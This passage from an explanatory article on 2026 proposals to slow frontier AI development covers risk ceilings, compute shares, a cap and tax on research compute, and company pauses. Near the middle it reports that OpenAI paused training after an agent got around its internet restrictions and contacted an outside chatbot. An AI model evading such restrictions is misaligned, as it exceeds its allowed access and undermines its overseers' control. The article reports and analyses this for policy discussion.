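The group admits that this ceiling is enormously high by aviation standards. It may also permit more total risk than it appears to, because if the rule stretched the same period to 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. To hold the total at 40 per cent, a government would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the slowdown went on.

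The risk estimates are the weakest part of a risk ceiling. METR's existing reviews of AI companies don't put numbers on the risk, which the rule requires. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers. A hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. AI Futures Project accepts that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Compute shares are therefore the safer choice until assessors can show that their estimates are reliable, even though a good risk ceiling would be better.

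### A cap and a tax on research compute

Calero would limit the compute each company uses for research and development in a year. He cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that the final training run takes only about 10 per cent of that total. A cap on single runs therefore does not limit most of the experiments that improve algorithms.

His plan has three parts: an absolute cap on research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. The caps are for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a model escaping human control, while the tax is for harms that grow steadily and give society time to adapt. Companies would pay more tax as research became more valuable, which would release some of the overhang but also mean that the tax slowed them less over time.

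Unlike the shares proposed by AI Futures Project, an absolute cap doesn't grow with a company's stock of chips. But it restrains only the companies that reach it, so smaller ones could catch up, whereas the shares apply to every frontier company in proportion to its size. Calero would raise the cap for companies with an approved argument that they can manage faster progress safely, which brings back some of the judgement that a risk ceiling requires.

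Companies could evade the cap by splitting into several firms or by recording research as customer use. Auditors could subtract customer use from a company's total compute as a rough check, but the check fails if the company has mislabelled its research. The separate cap on training runs helps because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments. Calero gives no figures for the cap on research or for the tax, so nobody can yet estimate how much his plan would slow progress or what it would cost.

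### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI Futures Project published its proposals a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed. The letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not propose a compute cap.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

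Both companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning. In late September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent had got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

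The companies began these pauses because of security concerns and what their models had done, not because a model had crossed a compute threshold, and they decided for themselves when to resume. A cap on training compute would not have been a good substitute, because an agent trained below the cap can still escape its restrictions.

Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls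 and outside auditors.

Frontier development continued, and METR's October review included unreleased Anthropic models. As of December 2026, the compute thresholds in the main European and American AI laws still only trigger obligations, and none caps training.

### If one country slows down alone

A country that caps training can't bind developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a third country overtook them. AI Impacts adds that strict American rules could drive companies abroad and make those rules irrelevant.

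AI Futures Project thinks a US pause would gain about a year. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but argues that Chinese companies would also slow down because they learn from American models and methods. American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, and the government could let them speed up again if China came close. Even on this more hopeful estimate, a domestic slowdown would be too short for the decades of research that MIRI thinks might be necessary. An international agreement could last much longer, but the countries would first have to agree on auditors they all trust.

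AI Futures Project writes that the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader of the post objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which could take longer than the forecasts allow. The group accepts that some of its proposals may require Congress to act.
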